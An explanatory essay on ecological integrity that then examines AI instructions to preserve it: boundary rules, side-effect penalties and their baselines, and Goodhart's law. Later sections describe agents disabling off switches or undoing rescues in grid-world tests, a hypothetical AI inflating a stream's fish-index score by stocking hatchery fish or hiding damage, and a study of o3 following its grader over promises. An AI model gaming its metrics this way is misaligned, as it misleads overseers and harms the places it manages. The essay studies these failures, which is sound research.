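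The Scioto's recovery is good evidence that the monitoring methods detect improvement and that pursuing integrity under the Clean Water Act can help a river. It is weaker evidence that integrity is real, because Rohwer and Marris could describe the same events as the return of 70 species. But that description omits the comparison with the fish that belong in the river, which "integrity" includes. If Ohio had released 70 species of tropical aquarium fish, the count would be the same, but few biologists would say that the river had recovered.

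Marris and Rohwer (2022), in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, replied that the concept's usefulness does not make integrity real or morally valuable. This is logically correct. Sailors have long navigated by the constellation Orion, and they can measure the angles between its stars, but those stars lie at very different distances and look like a group only from Earth. Marris and Rohwer similarly think that ecosystems look whole only on the short timescale of a human life.

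The comparison also supports Karr and colleagues. The angles between Orion's stars, as measured from Earth, are real even though the constellation is not a natural unit. Similarly, there is a fact about how closely the fish in one stream resemble those in the region's undisturbed streams, even if the fish in these streams do not form natural wholes.

The two sides therefore seem to mean different things by integrity. It is real if it means resemblance to a baseline, but at best a matter of degree if it means a unity that binds species together. Karr and Dudley's definition includes both meanings, since it requires a community that is "integrated" and also comparable to natural habitat. Karr's index measures resemblance to a baseline, so its success is little evidence that species form such a unity.

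Being real would not by itself make integrity valuable. A lake's distance from London is real, but nobody thinks a greater distance makes a lake better. In *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman distinguishes two ways an ecosystem might matter apart from its usefulness. The first is that people can value it for its own sake, as they value a painting. Someone who slashes a painting wrongs the people who care about it, but not the painting itself. Newman thinks ecosystems can have this kind of value. The second is that an ecosystem might itself be wronged. Newman doubts this is possible, because an ecosystem has no consciousness, interests or unified welfare.

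Newman illustrates the difference with an imaginary rainforest where an Indigenous community has lived for generations. To protect the ecosystem for its own sake, managers ban clearing and hunting. If the forest matters as a painting does, the reasons for the ban come from the people who value it, and the community's needs may well outweigh them. If people can wrong the forest itself, the ban looks more like a moral duty. But the managers may also be wronging the community, and Newman argues that calling both the forest and the people intrinsically valuable does not settle which should come first.

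Integrity could thus be valuable to people who care about it even if nobody has a duty to the ecosystem. They may care about how a forest works today or about how it came to be there.

### Historical and functional integrity

Scoville, who defends the concept of integrity, distinguishes historical from functional integrity. An ecosystem has historical integrity if people have modified it little, and functional integrity if it has the appropriate species and processes, such as nutrient cycling and periodic fires. The two overlap because he uses a place's history to help decide which species and processes are appropriate.

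He gives more weight to the functional side. People can live in a forest, hunt there and burn parts of it without destroying its integrity, as long as the appropriate species and processes can continue and adapt. Hunting deer where wolves have disappeared may even help. He also accepts that a natural event, such as a meteor strike, can damage integrity. He treats integrity as a matter of degree and would judge it on at least two scales, one for human influence and one for species and processes.

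Two imaginary forests test the distinction. In the first, a mining company clears an old forest and then replants it. Two centuries later the site has the same species as before, in the same numbers and places, with the same soil and the same rates of growth and decay. No real restoration could be this exact, but the example leaves history as the only difference between the original forest and its replacement. In the second, trees from three continents escape from gardens and spread over abandoned farmland on an island. After a century they form a tall forest full of introduced birds and insects. Its leaves decay, its streams run clear, and it grows back after storms.

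| | Original forest | Exact replanting | Introduced forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little modified by people | Yes | No | No |
| Long-established local species | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working natural processes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The replanted forest

An index built like Karr's would give the replanted forest the same score as the original. On Scoville's scales, the replanted forest would match the original on species and processes but do worse on human influence. Even that difference might fade, because he thinks human impacts can "wash out" of a site over time.

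Other philosophers would regard the difference as more important. According to Scoville, Robert Elliot held that natural systems get their value mainly from having arisen and developed without people. By that standard, the replanted forest is like a perfect forgery. Chapman defends restoration against critics who complain that it produces cultural artifacts. Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, describes a similar split between preservationists, who value nature because people have not humanized it, and restorationists, who value thriving biodiversity.

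The distinction between "end-state" and historical value, which Scoville (2013) takes up in *Historical Environmental Values*, explains the dispute. People who value nature in an end-state way care about properties it has now, such as diversity, so for them the original forest and an identical replanted one are equally valuable. On a historical view, part of nature's value comes from its particular past, so the replanted forest may be worth less.

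The dispute is therefore about the forest's value, not its condition. No survey of the trees, soil or animals could distinguish the replanted forest from the original. Only the company's records could. This makes historical integrity a poor measure of an ecosystem's condition, though it may still be a good reason not to clear the original. Some people care that a tree has stood in the same place for 500 years, and a replanted tree would not have that history. The animals that lost their homes when the company cleared the site would not benefit from a forest that matured two centuries later.

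An exact match within the forest's borders might not be enough for functional integrity either, because the forest's integrity depends partly on land outside it. According to *Is restoration chasing ghosts?*, a site can have all the right species and still be fragile and disconnected. If farmland now surrounds the replanted forest, animals and seeds may no longer arrive, and a species that dies out after a bad winter may not return.

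### The forest of introduced species

The island forest appears healthy, since it keeps working and grows back after storms. It would also have integrity if integrity required only working processes. Scoville cites the biologist Michael Soulé, who observed that processes such as photosynthesis and decomposition occur in nearly every ecosystem and that weedy newcomers can perform them. If so, these processes alone cannot distinguish the island forest from a native one. Scoville therefore treats native species as important to integrity, though not essential in every case.

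He adopts a test from Callicott and two colleagues rather than rejecting all newcomers. A species fails to be a "good citizen" if it displaces and harms its native or naturalized neighbors. The island's trees would probably pass because they spread over abandoned fields, where they had few neighbors to harm.

Suppose instead that they had invaded a native forest and shaded it out. They would have failed the good-citizen test while they were spreading, but after the last native tree died, they would have had none left to harm. To count that loss against today's forest, Scoville would have to compare it with the native one. A manager can use the test to decide whether to stop an invasion, but still needs a baseline to judge the forest after the invasion has succeeded.

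Scoville's definition of "native" creates another difficulty. It covers species that have lived in a place for hundreds of years and are well integrated into the local ecology. The island's trees might qualify in another two centuries, and the forest's integrity would then rise even if nothing else about it had changed. Scoville could reply that long residence is only evidence of integration, but then trees that are already well integrated should count as native now, however recently they arrived.

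Svenning's definition allows for introduced species, and under it the forest's integrity depends partly on what those species replaced. If they wiped out trees that grew nowhere else, the world lost part of its evolutionary heritage, and integrity fell. If farmers had cleared the native forest long before, and all its species survive on a neighboring island, the new forest might have considerable integrity.

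Rohwer and Marris could describe the island forest without deciding whether it has integrity. They could say that it is diverse and complex, that the people who grew up beside it love it, and, if it replaced trees that grew nowhere else, what the island had lost. Someone deciding whether to cut the forest down would need to know all of this, and would learn less from a single verdict on its integrity.

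## Asking an AI to preserve integrity instead of a boundary

Some researchers in AI safety want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and other agents, meaning things that act for themselves. A wetland is not an agent and has no clear boundary, so someone might tell an AI to preserve the wetland's integrity instead. That instruction would depend on scores and baselines that ecologists argue about.

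### Boundaries around agents

The proposal comes mainly from Andrew Critch, David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) and Chris Lakin. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions, according to Lakin (2023) in *Boundaries / Membranes*. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. He does not mean a social norm, and Lakin often says "membrane" to prevent that misunderstanding.

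Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An AI can respect a bacterium's boundary just by leaving its membrane intact, whereas it would have to work out whether the bacterium has preferences before it could satisfy them. Lakin applies this idea to safety in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. If an AI preserves a person's membrane, the person stays safe and in control of what is inside it, though their life may still go badly.

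Lakin suggests defining the membrane as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. If outside events start to affect the inside without passing through the blanket, something has pierced the membrane.

In a comment on Lakin's post, davidad gives a related test based on a simple model of a person who perceives, decides and moves. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than a model in which outside causes can bypass the senses. Ordinary speech does not pierce it, because the simple model includes hearing. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably does, because the simple model predicts that the person can walk to a nearby street.

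The test permits some terrible things. Withholding a cure from a dying person is not a violation, because davidad does not count omissions. Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the person is almost surely not a violation either. He would therefore add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere livable.

### Why a wetland has little for the rule to protect

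Water seeps in and out of a wetland, and seeds, insects and birds cross its edge. In *Riverside Bayview*, the Supreme Court found it far from obvious where the water ended. Even if someone drew a line around the wetland, a rule against crossing it would apply equally to migrating ducks and invasive carp.

Another comment on Lakin's post raises the same problem for a single cell. Cells take in nutrients, and some viruses also enter without tearing the membrane. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the boundary without mentioning what the cell needs.

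The animals in a marsh have boundaries that an AI could respect, such as a frog's skin, but the AI could still kill the frogs without touching them. If it diverted the stream that feeds the marsh, the frogs would die as the marsh dried out. Going by davidad's answer about food sources, the AI would almost surely not have violated a boundary.

One could extend davidad's test to the marsh itself by modeling how its water level and species usually change. Draining the marsh would make the model's predictions fail, so it would count as a violation. However, a model of how a marsh usually behaves is close to what ecologists call its natural range of variation, so the test would now contain a baseline. This extension and the larger step of replacing boundaries with integrity are both inferences from davidad's comment, which concerns agents. Lakin's post does not propose that replacement.

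### Comparing the two rules

| | Boundary rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Crossing a boundary without consent | Leaving a system in worse condition |
| What someone must define | Where the boundary is | What good condition is, and which system to score |
| Removing a tumor | Forbidden without consent | Permitted |
| Drying out a marsh from upstream | Probably permitted | Forbidden |
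| Removing invasive carp from a lake | Unclear | Permitted if the carp lower the score |

A boundary rule is attractive mainly because nobody has to define a good condition for whatever is inside the boundary, but the rule may also forbid help. Davidad has said that an AI following his plan could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not prevent deaths from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. Consent solves part of this problem for people, since a patient can agree to surgery, but it doesn't help with a lake, which cannot consent.

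An integrity rule permits intervention, but someone has to decide what counts as integrity. For most cancers this is easy, because the patient wants to live and doctors know what healthy tissue looks like. But people disagree about whether to restore the forest or keep the moor in the Welsh hills, so an AI told to preserve integrity there would have to take a side.

An integrity rule still needs a boundary, because the score has to apply to a defined unit. Suppose two neighboring lakes each score 60, and an AI moves carp from the first to the second, raising the first lake's score to 80 and lowering the second's to 40. The AI has gained 20 points if it is responsible only for the first lake, but nothing if it is responsible for the average of both.

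Still, a rough boundary may be enough for an integrity rule, because where the boundary lies determines only which effects count. Under a boundary rule, it would determine whether an action is allowed at all. A traceable unit such as a river basin could therefore work, provided the AI cannot improve its score by pushing damage outside the basin.

### Three things "preserve" could mean

An instruction to preserve a lake's integrity could mean any of the following:

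- Do not lower it.
- Stop anything from lowering it.
- Raise it.

Suppose a farmer upstream spreads fertilizer that will feed algae in the lake. An AI told only not to lower the lake's integrity itself can leave the farmer alone, but one told to stop anything from lowering it has to interfere. If the lake has a large catchment, that AI would have to supervise thousands of people. An AI told to raise integrity would also have to clean up pollution from decades ago, even if everyone nearby likes the lake as it is.

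The same choice arises with boundaries. Davidad's test covers only what the AI itself does, but another comment on Lakin's post asks for a way to protect people from anyone who would violate their boundaries. An AI that provided this protection would be more useful against attackers, but it would also have more power over everyone else.

Each instruction also implies a different comparison. For example, a lake might score 70 when the AI arrives. The score would have fallen to 60 without the AI, but it falls to 58 because the AI builds a jetty.

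| Instruction | Comparison | Points the AI must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lower integrity | 60, the score without the AI | 2 |
| Stop anything from lowering it | 70, the score at the start | 12 |
| Raise it | 100, the highest possible score | 42 |

The AI therefore needs an ecological baseline, which defines a good lake and is already part of the score, and a second baseline to determine which losses the AI is responsible for. This division is an inference, but it fits a remark in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that research on AI side effects uses a baseline to measure an agent's impact, not its performance.

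### How side-effect penalties met the baseline problem

A side-effect penalty charges an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the reward an AI agent receives for its task:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state)

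The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is well chosen, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large, but it will walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few seconds.

Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested three baselines in small simulated grid worlds. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi toward a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal. The agent could reach the goal just as fast without touching the sushi. But the person eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so under two of the three ways of measuring distance the agent took it off the belt. Under the third, the agent left the sushi alone only because it received the maximum penalty whatever it did.

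The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break.

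The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. On its own, this baseline misses delayed harm, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared what would happen later with and without the action. With that correction, the stepwise baseline avoided both faults in these tests.

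They also had to decide how to measure distance. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. In the simplest version, if the agent could have reached ten states and can now reach only seven, the penalty is 0.3.

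Another choice was whether to penalize every change or only losses. In one test with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for every change did not. But penalizing every change can discourage improvements. An instruction not to lower a lake's integrity forbids only losses, so an AI following it might need a separate rule about its off switch.

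Later researchers have kept using the stepwise baseline without settling the problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that doing nothing is not always safe and that agents should sometimes undo what they have done. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related penalty for changing how well an agent could pursue other goals, and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works.

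*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that these penalties work only in fairly simple settings, because they require the state of the world to be observable. Nobody can observe every fish and bacterium in a lake, so an AI would have to rely on samples, as ecologists do.

Another approach compares the AI's changes with a record of what the user has allowed, rather than with an imagined world without the AI. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading language models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs in which they achieved the goal. This approach resembles a boundary rule, and it suits an office, where a user can say which files an assistant may change. A lake has no user to give such permission, though the law can give it a representative.

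### A lake that is turning into a marsh

Krakovna and colleagues did not discuss ecosystems, so applying their baselines to a lake extrapolates from their small simulated worlds. Suppose an AI supplies a town with water from a lake that is 3 meters deep and naturally fills with 2 centimeters of sediment a year. In fifty years the lake will be 2 meters deep, and reeds will cover much of it.

With the starting-state baseline, the AI has a reason to dredge the lake and pull up the reeds, just as the agent had a reason to take the sushi. Replacing physical distance with an integrity score may help, depending on how the score is defined. If the score compares the catch with a fixed list of lake fish, it will fall as the marsh spreads, and an AI told to prevent any fall will still dredge. The AI can leave the sediment alone if the score instead uses a natural range of variation that includes the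 change from lake to marsh.

The inaction baseline has a different problem. Suppose a landslide blocks the stream that feeds the lake, and the AI earns a reward for clearing it. Without the AI, the fish would have died. If the penalty counts every difference from that outcome, the living fish are a side effect, and the AI has a reason to push the rocks back afterward. An integrity score shows which changes are for the worse, so a penalty that counts only losses would ignore the living fish and remove this reason. But the AI would still have to estimate the lake's condition after decades without its intervention, and the estimate would become less reliable each year.

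The stepwise baseline lets the lake fill naturally and does not encourage the AI to undo its rescue, but it is weaker against slow damage. Suppose the AI can draw off an extra centimeter of water each year, which the lake never regains. Each centimeter earns 2 points and carries a penalty of 1 point. With the stepwise baseline, the AI is penalized once for each centimeter, so it gains a net 1 point every year until the lake is dry. With either of the other baselines, it is penalized every year for each centimeter still missing, so by the third year the penalties for the first centimeter exceed the 2 points it earned.

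*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* treats this accumulation of penalties as a fault. It is a fault when the agent has moved a vase to safety, but it protects the lake. The stepwise baseline leaves out past losses, much as the shifting baselines of fisheries scientists do, and gives the AI no reason to repair them. If the AI opened a sluice for maintenance and forgot to close it, the open sluice would become part of the next baseline.

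Groner and colleagues use the term "coerced regimes" for ecosystems that persist only with constant outside input, such as polluted lakes that people treat with chemicals. If an AI runs the treatment, the lake collapses when the AI does nothing. An AI that is penalized only for doing more harm than inaction would is therefore not penalized for any other harm that the collapse would have caused anyway. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same flaw using an AI that drives a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the AI would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it.

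### A machine to keep a place wild

In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis imagined an AI whose only task was to protect wild land. Their "wildness creator" would control sensors and machines across a site, learn its own strategies, and counter every form of human influence. Yong's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, suggests it might block noise and artificial light, redirect water, destroy litter, or send drones to kill invasive species. It would also hide its work so that visitors thought the place was untouched, according to Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020).

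Cantrell and his colleagues did not recommend building one, and Cantrell told Yong that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek. They were exploring a paradox. As Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell taught, describes it, reducing human influence on nature requires more and more human interference.

*Designing Autonomy* (2017), a review on the scholarly blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, compares the machine with a driverless car. The car has a clear goal, reaching its destination, and clear constraints, such as staying on the road, but the wildness creator has neither. For example, it is unclear whether the machine may kill some members of a species that becomes very common. It could aim to save rare species, keep a particular set of species together, or maximize what the ecosystem provides to people. The review cites a reply by Galaz and Mouazen, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic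 Transparency* (2018), for the point that choosing among such goals depends on values.

A machine that learns its own strategies would still depend on the choice of baseline. Ellis mentions a robot that Australian scientists built to kill crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. The starfish eat coral and sometimes multiply rapidly, but they are native, so whether an outbreak counts as damage or natural variation depends on the baseline.

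Historical integrity requires that people have modified a place little, so constant management almost certainly rules it out. A machine that chose its own strategies would still be a human influence, because people would have built it, put it there and told it to keep the place wild. Whatever it did would be part of the site's history of human modification, and hiding the machinery would only make that history harder to detect. A reader of the blog's review raised a similar question about how a lack of detectable human influence today relates to the events that produced it.

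Functional integrity could survive. One test, which follows from Groner and colleagues' account of coerced regimes, is to imagine switching the machine off. If the site would then deteriorate, the machine was maintaining its order, and the site's own integrity is low. If it would keep functioning, it has integrity but no longer needed the machine.

The test is unfair where the human pressure is also constant. If a factory pollutes a stream every day, a filter has to run every day, and a marsh that dies without the filter may still be able to organize itself in clean water. This suggests a more modest machine that works at the edge of a site, filtering pollution and blocking noise while leaving everything inside alone. It would give the marsh something like a membrane, which an AI could respect. The membrane would have to let ducks in and out, and it could not keep out a warming climate.

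Temporary management does less damage to integrity. *How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?* discusses the Iberian lynx, which people bred in captivity and released. The animals are probably free to live in their own way again, but they are less wild in another sense because people established the new populations. Volpe, Higgs and colleagues similarly note in *Bionovelty and ecological restoration* that designed ecosystems need maintenance but that some could eventually sustain themselves.

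Park managers already face this conflict without AI. The National Park Service's *What Future for the Wildness of Wilderness in the Anthropocene?* expects growing tension between keeping an area wild and preserving its other natural conditions. If a warming climate is killing a native tree, rangers can water it or let the forest change, and either choice gives up something wilderness protection was meant to keep.

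The machine could also change how people behave. Zona-M objects that someone could pollute as much as they liked and leave the consequences to the AI. Eric Higgs, one of the researchers who wrote about designed ecosystems, told Yong that protecting nature works only if people are invested in caring for it. A machine built to remove every human influence would also exclude the volunteers who plant trees and clear litter.

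### AI that protects the biosphere

Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, proposes a rule for the whole living world. His main argument is short:

1. Harming the biosphere harms humans.
2. AI should not harm humans.
3. So AI should not harm the biosphere.

The first premise is plausible for large harms, since people depend on the biosphere for oxygen, water and food, but less so for the loss of one small marsh or a rare snail. Korecki defines harm as breaking the cycles of life or destroying living systems on a scale from which they cannot recover. He does not count every death as harm, because animals naturally eat each other. The argument therefore protects a single lake less than an integrity score would.

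Korecki also offers two simpler definitions of harm. One is a reduction in the number of living beings that natural systems can support. Taken literally, it could count fertilizing a lake as harmless, because the lake would have far more algae. The other, which resembles relative reachability, is a significant loss of the biosphere's future possibilities. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that two related side-effect penalties protect the agent's own options. An AI with pumps and a frog hatchery could drain a marsh and keep the option to refill and restock it, but restocking would not help the frogs that had died.

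Korecki chose a rule against harm because he thinks it is easier to tell what damages the biosphere than what makes it flourish. In the terms used above, his rule forbids the AI from lowering integrity but does not require the AI to raise it. He is right about clear cases such as large-scale deforestation. In harder cases, people cannot identify harm without a baseline, so his rule does not avoid the dispute over the Welsh moor. He also warns against using AI to optimize the biosphere, because helping one species may hurt another, and would rather use AI to learn how natural systems work.

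Existing models may not protect wild nature without such a rule. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, and every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. But the benchmark concerns individual animals, and an agent that spared them all might still drain the marsh they live in.

Developers commonly train AI on people's judgements of its answers. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng propose adding "Earth feedback" from five sources, including environmental sensors, models of the planet and Indigenous knowledge. When asked to plan a factory's production, their system would report the effects on water, climate and wildlife alongside the profits, and people would choose among the options.

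They admit that nobody can combine carbon levels, extinction rates and water use into a single training signal without value judgements. Suter made the same complaint about composite indices. A commenter on their proposal raises the baseline problem by asking whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change. Showing people the effects separately avoids some of the difficulty, because they can decide how much each one matters. But someone still has to choose which effects to show and how to measure them.

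Ukpaka (2024), in *The ethical implications of using artificial intelligence*, emphasizes procedure more. He would limit the use of AI in ecosystems to cases where the benefits outweigh the dangers and the people affected take part in the decision. One of the objections he lists, a loss of authenticity, is similar to the worry about historical integrity.

Morris and Peng's study of environmental law suggests how someone could speak for an ecosystem. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and authorized two representatives to act for it. An AI could ask such guardians for permission before intervening, much as a surgeon asks a patient. This use of guardians is an inference, but it would supply the consent that is missing when a boundary rule is applied to a river, and the AI would not have to decide for itself what the river's integrity required.

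The guardians would still need a standard, and they could choose a bad one. They would also need to be independent of the people who want to use the river. When an Indian court declared the Ganga and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017, it appointed serving government officials as guardians, although the same administrations had failed for decades to control the pollution. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later.

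## What happens when an AI is rewarded for an integrity score

If an agency puts an AI in charge of a stream and rewards it for raising the stream's score on Karr's index, the AI could repair the stream, or it could find an easier way to change what the biologists catch.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

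*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on how many questions they ask. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

Karr built his index to assess streams that nobody was managing for their score. In such streams, darters are good evidence of a clean stream bed, but they would be much weaker evidence if an AI rewarded for the score had stocked them from a hatchery.

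### Stocking Station 6

In June 1975, a crew caught 63 fish at Station 6, the Indiana farm stream that scored 32, and 36 of them were omnivores. Suppose an AI releases 118 insect-eating fish there: 108 minnows of species the stream already has, five johnny darters and five white suckers. The next crew catches all of them along with the original 63. The table shows the actual catch and the hypothetical one, with the grades in parentheses.

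| Metric | Before stocking | After stocking |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 (3) | 8 (3) |
| Darter species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Sucker species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) |
| Intolerant species | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Green sunfish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Hybrids | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Fish caught | 63 (3) | 181 (5) |
| Omnivores | 57% (1) | 19.9% (5) |
| Insect-eating minnows | 43% (5) | 75% (5) |
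| Top carnivores | 0% (1) | 0% (1) |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| **Score** | **32 (Poor)** | **42 (Fair)** |

Four grades rise, for a total of ten points. The omnivore grade rises by four, although all 36 omnivores are still there, and the grades for catch size, darters and suckers rise by two each. The AI must add at least 118 fish to get all ten points, because with 117 the omnivores would make up exactly 20 percent of the catch, and Karr required less than 20 percent.

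The water and the channel have not changed, yet the score has risen by more than twice the 4-point difference that Karr and his colleagues later accepted as evidence of a real change. By Karr and Dudley's definition, the stream's integrity has not improved, because the stream is no better able to support these fish.

Karr's sampling advice would make the trick easier. He thought 100 meters of a small stream was enough for a sample, and he preferred to take the main sample in early summer. An AI that knew where and when the crew would come could stock that stretch with fish just before they arrived.

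An AI might get a smaller reward for repairing a stream than for stocking it with hatchery fish, because sensitive fish do not always return after a repair, as in Minnesota. If the AI were rewarded every year, it might get nothing for reopening the channel and ten points for adding the hatchery fish.

An AI told only not to lower the score could use the same method to hide damage. For example, it could divert part of the stream to a farm and release enough fish to keep the score at 32.

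### When conservation scores become targets

A similar worry applies to a global index of extinction risk for plants, which is based on a sample of several thousand species. *Green Plants in the Red* points out that conservationists could improve the index by helping only the sampled species, while the rest fared no better. The paper argues that the size and variety of the sample reduce this risk.

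England provides evidence from an actual market. Since February 2024, most new developments there have had to deliver a 10 percent gain in biodiversity, which developers calculate in units:

units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness ranges from 2 for common habitats to 8 for the most valuable, and condition from 1 to 3. Strategic significance adds at most 15 percent.

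Suppose a developer owns 5 hectares of common grassland in poor condition. Multiplying area, distinctiveness and condition gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 units. If the developer builds on 4 hectares and turns the fifth into a more distinctive grassland in good condition, that hectare is worth 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 units. The biodiversity score rises by 20 percent, although only a fifth of the land is still grassland. The full metric discounts habitat that does not exist yet, so the developer would have to keep more land than this. The developer could still exchange a large area for a smaller one with a higher score.

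Whether such exchanges help wildlife depends on how well the units reflect it. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, trapped beetles, spiders and other ground invertebrates on 36 parcels of land in southern England. They found no reliable relationship between a parcel's score for distinctiveness and condition and the number of animals or species in it. The closest result was from May 2023, when higher-scoring parcels had more animals, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

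The study was too small to detect a weak relationship. Duffus and colleagues reply that officials apply the metric one site at a time, so the differences should be obvious even in a small sample. They also found a perverse incentive. Grassland scores lower if scattered scrub or bare ground covers more than 5 percent of it, so a landowner can gain units by removing them, even though both are useful to invertebrates.

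In *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats*, Miles, Duffus and colleagues calculated how many biodiversity units a landowner would gain by converting a hectare of cropland. Of 131 possible results, 54 were worth fewer units than the cropland, including native deciduous woodland in any condition. In 49 of those cases, discounts for habitats that are slow or difficult to create caused the loss.

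Because of those discounts, a developer who destroys an old wood has to replace it with a much larger one, and Miles and colleagues conclude that the metric discourages damage to valuable habitat. But the discounts also discourage landowners from planting new woods. Early figures from the market show that almost half of the habitat area landowners have promised is a single type of grassland, which is quick to create.

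None of this shows that a good measure got worse once it was rewarded. Duffus and colleagues did not compare the metric before and after it became law, so it may always have been a poor guide to invertebrates. Miles and colleagues had no data on prices or costs. The grassland figures do suggest that landowners supply what earns units, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect.

The recovery of Ohio's Scioto River suggests that using a score in regulation does not always have this effect. One likely reason is that the state used its scores to decide how far to reduce discharges, so polluters had to release cleaner water rather than increase the number of darters.

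### AI models that try to please their grader

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell from good scores which kind of model they have.

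*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

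The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preferences made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. In a separate set of coding tests, later versions also more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on style choices such as quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

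The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 percent is less alarming than it looks. The 9 percent is more revealing, since it suggests the model became honest largely because it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

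They did not test an AI that manages land or water, so applying their results to a stream is an inference. An AI of this kind might look after a stream well while that was the best way to raise the score, then start stocking hatchery fish when it worked out that the crew only counts what it catches. Its earlier record would give no warning of the change. Punishing the AI for stocking might not help much. Højmark and colleagues caution that such training may only teach a model what its graders reward in particular situations, without changing what it is trying to achieve.

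### Minimum grades for each metric

The agency could require a minimum grade on every metric instead of rewarding the total, so that extra minnows could not make up for missing sunfish. Bull, Taylor and colleagues propose similar safeguards for Dutch dairy farming in *Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity* (2025). They combined seven indicators from 8,950 farms into one index of harm to biodiversity. Imported feed accounts for most of the harm in the index and nitrogen pollution for little, although nitrogen is an important cause of biodiversity loss within the Netherlands. Farmers who tried only to lower the total could neglect nitrogen, so Bull and colleagues set a separate limit for each indicator, such as 44,000 tonnes for ammonia emissions.

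If every metric at Station 6 had to reach a grade of 3, the stocked stream would fail, because it still has a 1 for sunfish, intolerant species and top carnivores. The AI could raise all three grades by adding two rock bass. Karr lists the rock bass as a member of the sunfish family, an intolerant species and a top carnivore. Two rock bass in a catch of 183 would be 1.1 percent, enough for a 3 on top carnivores, and one species is enough for a 3 on each of the other two metrics. The catch would also include nine species, the number that earned Wertz Woods a 5. The score would rise to 50, or Good, with no grade below 3.

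Minimum grades prevent eclipsing, but someone could still fake every metric. Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a fixed standard rather than for the highest possible score. This removes the incentive to raise the score beyond the standard, but the stocked stream would still meet any standard up to 50.

### Measures the AI does not know about

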